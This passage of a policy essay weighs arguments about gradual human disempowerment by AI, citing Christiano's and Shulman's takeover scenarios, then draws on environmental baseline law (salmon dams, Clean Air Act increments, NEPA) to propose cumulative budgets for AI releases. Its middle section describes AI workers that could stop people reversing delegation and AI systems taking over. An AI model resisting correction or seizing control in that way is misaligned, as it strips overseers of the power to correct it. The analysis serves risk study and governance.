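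None of these surveys measures influence. The housing office would answer yes to the Census question from the first stage, when AI only drafted letters, and its answer would not change at later stages. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot for a slogan counts the same as a company that lets AI choose its suppliers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* goes further by asking which business functions and tasks involve AI, but people can use AI for a task and still make all the decisions. They may even gain influence, for example if a tenant uses a chatbot to understand her lease and challenge an eviction. Changes in these figures, such as the rise from 17% to 20%, are therefore poor evidence for or against Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

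### Would people resist?

A slow change gives people time to object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička expects more resistance, partly because AI now threatens skilled professionals who may be better at organising. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

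The criticism is partly fair. Both papers spend much more time on forces that make the problem worse than on forces that might stop it. But Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes and protests, though they argue that these will stop working. The writers had bargaining power because the studios needed their scripts, and a studio that could get equally good scripts from AI could wait out a strike. The machine-breakers are also a doubtful precedent, because the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived, as Jedlička concedes.

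If countries do diverge, those that keep people in charge could serve as a comparison group for the rest, like the hospitals still waiting for an AI tool. But they might not serve as one for long. *What failure looks like* describes states that slow their adoption of AI and then fall behind economically and militarily.

The researcher Carl Shulman made a different objection in the comments on that post. He thought the halfway state was unstable. If AI systems mostly did what people wanted, people would use them to repair the damage, and if people had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose control completely. Christiano had written earlier in the exchange that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. But he accepted that if they failed, the last period in which they could act might look brief from outside, perhaps a year or so before AI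 systems took over. An annual statistic would then come out only once or twice in that period.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why the chance to correct course might end. Once people have delegated most work to billions of AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the workers could stop them from reversing the decision. The housing office faces a mild version of this problem at the fourth stage. Only three of its officials still know how to decide a case, so it can't go back to deciding 10,000 by hand, however strongly the public wants it to. It could have done so quite easily at the second stage, when it still had 30 such officials. Gradual change therefore allows correction mostly in the early stages, when there is the least sign that it's needed.

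### No agreed measure of influence

Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of the systems they describe have no outside reference point. Simple measures, such as the share of decisions made by people, can overstate or understate the loss of human influence. Suppose people make a million decisions a year and AI systems add 99 million trivial ones, such as when to dim the lights in an empty corridor. The human share falls from 100% to 1%, but nobody has lost any influence. In the housing office's second stage, the human share stays at 100% while officials' influence may be disappearing.

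This is a strong objection to any single index of human influence, and to setting a legal limit on one, but a weaker objection to narrow measurements like the test files, which have a definite meaning within one office. An auditor who found the same decline in housing, tax and immigration offices would have good evidence of a general trend without having to define influence for the whole of society.

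### Accepting a new normal

People may also see everything that has changed and be glad of it. Few people miss the attendants who once operated lifts, and an applicant who needs a home may care far more about a quick and correct answer than about who gave it. Shifting baseline syndrome is the mistake of not knowing what has been lost, so it doesn't describe people who know and still prefer the present. They have changed their minds. Even Kulveit and colleagues say that a culture made mostly by AI would not be obviously bad in itself, but they object that people would be much less able to steer it.

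One way to tell whether people accept a change or have forgotten what came before is to show them the whole change at once. The housing office could ask a panel of citizens to compare its first year with its tenth, including the number of wrong decisions and the number of officials who can still do the job. Annual approvals can't replace this comparison, because people may accept every step and still reject the total, as Quinn's self-torturer does. If the panel prefers the tenth year, the office has a much better claim to public consent than if it had only passed a series of tests.

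The change itself may have shaped the panel's preferences. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture influences what people want, and if AI systems supply most of the panel's news and advice, its approval is less independent than it looks. But people in the first year were also influenced by the culture of their time, and there is no reason to let them overrule everyone who comes later. People in 1900 would have rejected many changes that we have good reason to value.

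Approval means more when people could have said no and stopped the change. If the office kept ten officials practised at making decisions, it could train others and return to human decisions within a year or two, so the panel would have a real choice. Keeping them would cost a quarter of the original payroll every year. A panel might reasonably find that too much for a housing office but worth paying for a court or an army.

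## Environmental law: fixed baselines and limits on the total

Economists have long studied how people can lose something most of them wanted to keep without anyone deciding to give it up. *The tyranny of small decisions* (Kahn, 1966) uses the example of Ithaca, New York, which lost its passenger trains. Most residents would have preferred to keep them, but on each trip they chose to drive, fly or take the bus, and eventually the service ended. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn argues that when the market adds up a hundred consumers' small choices into a large one, those consumers would not necessarily have voted for the large one.

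Kahn's travellers hadn't forgotten the trains, and none of them had misjudged a trip. Nobody had asked them whether Ithaca should have a railway.

The ecologist William Odum applied the idea to nature in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). He points out that owners destroyed almost half of the coastal marshland in Connecticut and Massachusetts between 1950 and 1970 by converting hundreds of small tracts, though nobody planned a loss of that size. Drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami, added one at a time, damaged the Florida Everglades in the same way. Odum thinks the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if asked. That is plausible, but he cites no poll.

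He wanted higher levels of government to set limits for lower ones but doubted they would, because a politician can decide about one tract of land far more easily than about a coast. American law had already tried to set such limits. Congress passed the main laws between 1969 and 1977, and agencies and courts have argued about their baselines ever since.

### Adding to the baseline or subtracting it

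Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency that wants to build, run or license something that may affect a protected species must first consult a wildlife agency. The wildlife agency writes a "biological opinion" on whether the action is likely to jeopardise the species. The opinion starts from the "environmental baseline", which includes the effects of all past and present human activity in the area and the expected effects of federal projects that have already gone through consultation.

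This baseline moves, since each approved project becomes part of it. But it needn't allow a gradual decline, because the wildlife agency is supposed to add the new project's effects to the baseline and judge the total. Suppose a fish population needs 1,000 breeding adults to survive, has fallen to 1,050, and would lose 80 more to a new project. The loss is less than 8% of the current population, but it would leave only 970 adults, which is too few. The agency can object to the project on that basis without knowing how large the population was historically.

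Problems arise when an agency subtracts the baseline instead of adding to it. This happened on the Columbia and Snake rivers in the Pacific Northwest, where young salmon must pass a series of federal dams to reach the sea. In 2000 the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that running the dams as proposed would jeopardise eight kinds of salmon and steelhead trout. In 2004 it concluded that running them for another ten years would jeopardise none of the 13 protected kinds, although it cited no improvement in the fish's condition or in the dams' effects on them.

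The fisheries service had changed its method. It compared the proposed operation of the dams with a hypothetical "reference operation", the way of running the existing dams that it considered best for fish. It also included much of the dams' work, such as irrigation, flood control and power generation, in the baseline because it considered the operators legally obliged to do it. Suppose 40 of every 100 young salmon would die at the dams under the proposed operation and 36 under the reference operation. This method attributes only four deaths to the proposal. The service would consider everything else affecting the salmon only if those four deaths made an appreciable difference.

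The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this method in *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008). It reasoned that the method would allow a species to disappear as long as each step was modest, and that this "slow slide into oblivion" was one of the harms the Act was meant to prevent. The court accepted that the dams' existence belonged in the baseline. But Congress had set broad goals such as flood control without saying exactly how to meet them, so how to run the dams was still a choice, and the effects of that choice had to be counted.

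The fisheries service had also considered only whether the fish would survive, not whether they could recover. The court required it to consider both, since a species can survive long after recovery has become impossible. Looking only at survival raises the same concern as Pauly's account of fish stocks, where the target shrinks along with the stock.

The government worried that adding up all the harms to a species would forbid any federal action once the species was in trouble. The Ninth Circuit answered that an action jeopardises a species only if it makes the species' condition worse, so agencies may still take actions that help the species or leave it no worse off. This limit is sensible, but it means the Act can leave a species in danger indefinitely, because it prevents further harm more reliably than it reduces existing harm.

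### Renewing a licence for old dams

When an agency renews a licence, it has to decide whether to treat the continued activity as a new action or as part of the existing situation. The D.C. Circuit's *American Rivers v. FERC* (2018) concerned a new 30-year licence that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had granted the Alabama Power Company in 2013. The licence covered seven hydroelectric developments on the Coosa River, mostly in Alabama, the oldest dating from the 1920s.

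The Fish and Wildlife Service, which advised FERC on protected species, acknowledged that the dams had permanently changed the river and had probably helped drive several species extinct. But it wrote that the relicensing "cannot take into account the historic impacts". It predicted that the project could harm or kill up to 100% of several protected mussels and snails in some stretches of the river, yet concluded that the project would not jeopardize the species' continued existence.

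In court, the government argued that these animals had lived in degraded conditions since at least 1964 and that the new licence would improve some of those conditions, for example by guaranteeing a minimum flow in one stretch. That argument is reasonable if the only question is whether the licence makes things worse than last year. The judges objected that the dams were still doing damage by trapping sediment and changing the water's flow and chemistry, and that the wildlife agency couldn't exclude this damage by calling it part of the baseline. They also wanted an explanation of why losing every mussel in a stretch of river wouldn't matter. The government suggested that the species also lived elsewhere, but this wasn't in the biological opinion.

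FERC had found that the project would have no significant effect on the environment. According to the D.C. Circuit, FERC's own records indicated otherwise. The turbines might kill up to 1.3 million fish a year. At one of the dams in 2014, oxygen levels were too low for many species 57.8% of the time when the plant wasn't generating. The court cancelled the licence and sent the case back to FERC.

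Neither judgment requires a comparison with a river that has no dams. The Ninth Circuit had held in an earlier case with the same name that FERC needn't use a pre-project baseline, according to the summary in the Hydropower Reform Coalition's *American Rivers v. FERC (II)* (1999). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) thought it unclear how far the Coosa decision would change the usual practice of starting from existing conditions. Agencies may still start from existing conditions, but they can't use that baseline to ignore continuing harm.

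In March 2026 a federal court in Oregon ruled again on the Columbia and Snake river dams. According to *Endangered Species Act Evolving* (Ibrahim, 2026), the fisheries service had once more put the dams' general operation in the baseline and measured only the proposed changes, and the court again found this unlawful. The case then went to appeal.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Interagency Cooperation Regulations* (2025) is a proposed rule that would redefine the baseline as the "current" condition of the species, evaluated at the time of the proposed action. The agencies describe this as their existing practice. A bill in Congress, described in the House Committee on Natural Resources' *ESA Amendments Act of 2025* (2026), would go further by including existing structures and the future effects of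 their physical existence in the baseline by statute.

Such definitions matter more when the wildlife agency subtracts the baseline, because any effect assigned to the baseline is then left out of the basic analysis. If the agency instead adds the baseline to the effects of the new action, an effect counts whichever one it belongs to.

### An allowance for dirtier air

The Clean Air Act limits cumulative change more directly, with a dated baseline and a numerical limit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national standards for common pollutants. Where the air was much cleaner than the standards required, industry could have polluted up to the legal maximum. In 1977 Congress therefore limited how far pollution in areas with clean air may rise above the baseline. The permitted rise is called the increment.

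For nitrogen dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from burning fuel, the annual average may rise by 2.5 micrograms per cubic metre in large national parks and wilderness areas and by 25 in most of the rest of the country. The first application after 8 February 1988 for a permit for a major new source of pollution sets the baseline date for its area. From then on, almost every increase uses up part of the increment, including increases from traffic and small businesses that don't need this kind of permit. Major sources built since February 1988 count even if the area's baseline date came later.

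Suppose the air in a valley contains 20 micrograms of nitrogen dioxide per cubic metre on the baseline date. The increment allows the concentration to reach 45, well below the national annual standard of about 100. Three companies apply one after another to build plants whose fumes reach the same spot.

| Applicant | Rise it would cause | Total rise above the baseline | Decision | Increment left afterwards |
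|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 11 | permit | 14 |
| Second | 9 | 20 | permit | 5 |
| Third | 7 | 27 | refuse | 5 |

The regulator refuses the third plant although it would pollute least and the air would still meet the national standard. The company can install better equipment to bring its own contribution down to 5, pay another plant to make a binding cut of 2, or build somewhere its fumes don't add to the others'.

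This may be unfair to the third company, since the first applicant gets the largest share only because it arrived early. The first applicant can't simply waste the allowance, because the Act requires every major new plant to use the best available pollution controls, however much of the increment is left. States may also divide the increment differently. If a state let each applicant use no more than half of what remained, the first could still take 11, but the second would have to cut its share from 9 to 7 and the third from 7 to 3.5. The third company would get a permit if it could meet that limit, and the fourth would have an even smaller share available.

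The third company has a stronger complaint against the plants that were there before the baseline date. Their existing pollution is part of the 20-microgram baseline and uses none of the increment. Closing one of them could free more room than the third company needs. A fixed baseline favours whoever was already polluting when it was set, and dividing the increment more evenly among newcomers doesn't change that.

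The baseline date can also come late. If nobody applied for a permit in a valley until 2010, its baseline includes the pollution from traffic growth up to then. The increment limits later increases in pollution but doesn't require a return to the air quality of 1970.

Tracking the increment is harder than the table suggests, because a baseline with an exact date can still have a disputed value. Regulators mostly use computer models to calculate how much of the increment remains, based on changes in emissions since the baseline date. They therefore need to know what each source emitted at the time, though they don't need old air measurements from every location. In the early 2000s, North Dakota and the EPA disagreed about whether sulphur dioxide in Theodore Roosevelt National Park had exceeded its increment, partly because they estimated emissions in the baseline period differently.

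An area can get a larger increment, up to 50 micrograms for nitrogen dioxide, if the state reclassifies it. Reclassification requires public hearings and the agreement of local governments. The residents may well prefer the jobs to the cleaner air, but somebody has to put the large decision to them, which nobody did in Ithaca.

### Studying the total without limiting it

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) covers far more than air or endangered species, but it requires less. Before a major federal action, an agency must study its environmental effects. If they might be significant, the agency must write a full environmental impact statement, but it can then go ahead even if the effects are bad. The D.C. Circuit calls the statute's main function "information-forcing".

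From 1978, regulations under NEPA required agencies to consider cumulative impacts, meaning the effect of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. The definition expressly included actions that are minor individually but significant together. The regulations also barred agencies from splitting a project into pieces so that none looked significant. The environmental group Heartwood noted that the 2024 version still contained this rule.

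An agency could accept this duty and still perform it badly. On the Coosa, FERC agreed that it had to account for the dams' past effects but gave them little attention. It also didn't analyse how the dams' continuing effects would combine with those of another 30 years of operation. One case doesn't show how common such failures were.

Cumulative assessment is hard to do well because it has no obvious place to stop. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court considered an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The railway agency's impact statement was more than 3,600 pages long, but a lower court found it inadequate, partly because it hadn't fully examined the extra drilling the railway might encourage or the refining of the oil hundreds of miles away.

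The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. The majority held that courts must defer substantially to agencies about how far such a study should reach, and that the agency didn't have to assess separate projects such as new wells and refineries. Three justices reached the same result on the narrower ground that the railway agency had no authority to reject the line because of what other people would do with the oil. That is a good reason not to require a much longer study from this agency. But if the body that approves the railway and the body that approves the refinery each treat the other's project as separate, nobody may assess the total.

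The judgment concerned other people's projects. It didn't decide whether an agency may ignore the damage already done by the dams it is relicensing, and it didn't affect the Endangered Species Act. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality changed cumulative assessment more by repealing the regulations it had issued in 1978. The Department of the Interior dates the repeal to 11 April 2025, and the council confirmed it in a final rule in January 2026. Departments have since been replacing their own rules. USDA's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), for example, removed several sets of regulations from the department's agencies.

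NEPA still requires agencies to study reasonably foreseeable effects, but its provision on impact statements doesn't use the word "cumulative". Agencies can still choose to add up past and present harm, but it is now much harder to force them to, because the NEPA part of the Coosa judgment relied on a definition that no longer exists.

### What a shared budget would need

Applying any of this to AI releases is an inference from environmental law. The increment is the most tempting model because it limits the total, as in the example of ten releases. It requires something to measure, a starting date, someone to keep a running total and someone with the power to refuse permission.

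Measurement is the hardest part of this approach to apply to AI. Nitrogen dioxide from three plants adds up, and each microgram is equally harmful whichever plant emits it. Accidents with chatbots also add up in this way if the chatbots have different users. If five chatbots each seriously mislead 100 people a year, a regulator could limit the total to 600 and refuse a sixth that would add 150.

Help with weapons doesn't simply add up across models. In the earlier laboratory example, a new model raised novices' success rate by 30 points, to 40%. A second, equally capable model might leave the rate at 40%. A regulator with a budget of 35 points would count 30 against the first developer and none against the second, even though either model alone would have raised the rate by 30 points. A ceiling on the success rate that any available model, or combination of models, may produce would suit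 this danger better than a budget divided among developers.

Whatever the regulator measures, it also needs to know whether a used allowance can be recovered. When a power plant closes, the valley gets back the increment the plant used, but an open-weight model's share of a budget may never become available again. This is an argument for counting such releases more heavily against the budget, or at least for leaving a larger reserve.

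The starting date matters less than having measurements from it. If regulators chose 2021, they would have to reconstruct what people could do then, as North Dakota and the EPA had to reconstruct old emissions. If they chose the present, they could measure it directly, but the baseline would include everything AI has already changed. Those changes would not count against the limit, just as smoke from the valley's older plants did not.

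A limit on the total also requires someone to add up releases from every developer, including small ones. States do this for air pollution under federal supervision, and they can require plants to report. An AI company can't do it for the industry because it knows its own test results but little about its competitors' safeguards. A government testing body might be able to, if every developer had to submit comparable results. The limit would also answer part of the objection that fixed baselines put careful developers at a disadvantage, because it would bind their careless rivals too, at least within one country.

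NEPA shows that the accounts may achieve little if nobody has to act on them. The Endangered Species Act has more force, because an agency has to change a project that would jeopardise a species. But Congress allowed a committee of senior officials, known as the God Squad, to exempt an activity from the Act even if a species may die out as a result. Ibrahim reports that on 31 March 2026 the committee met for the first time in 30 years and unanimously exempted oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico on grounds of national security, despite the possible effects on the endangered Rice's whale. Several groups have challenged the decision in court.

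An AI budget would probably need a similar exemption, since a government might want a powerful model for its own defence whatever the accounts showed. The danger is that the government would use the exemption every time. But an exemption is at least recorded, with a date and the names of the people who granted it. The fisheries service's reference operation affected the salmon in much the same way as an exemption would have, but it took a lawsuit to establish that the service had made an exception.
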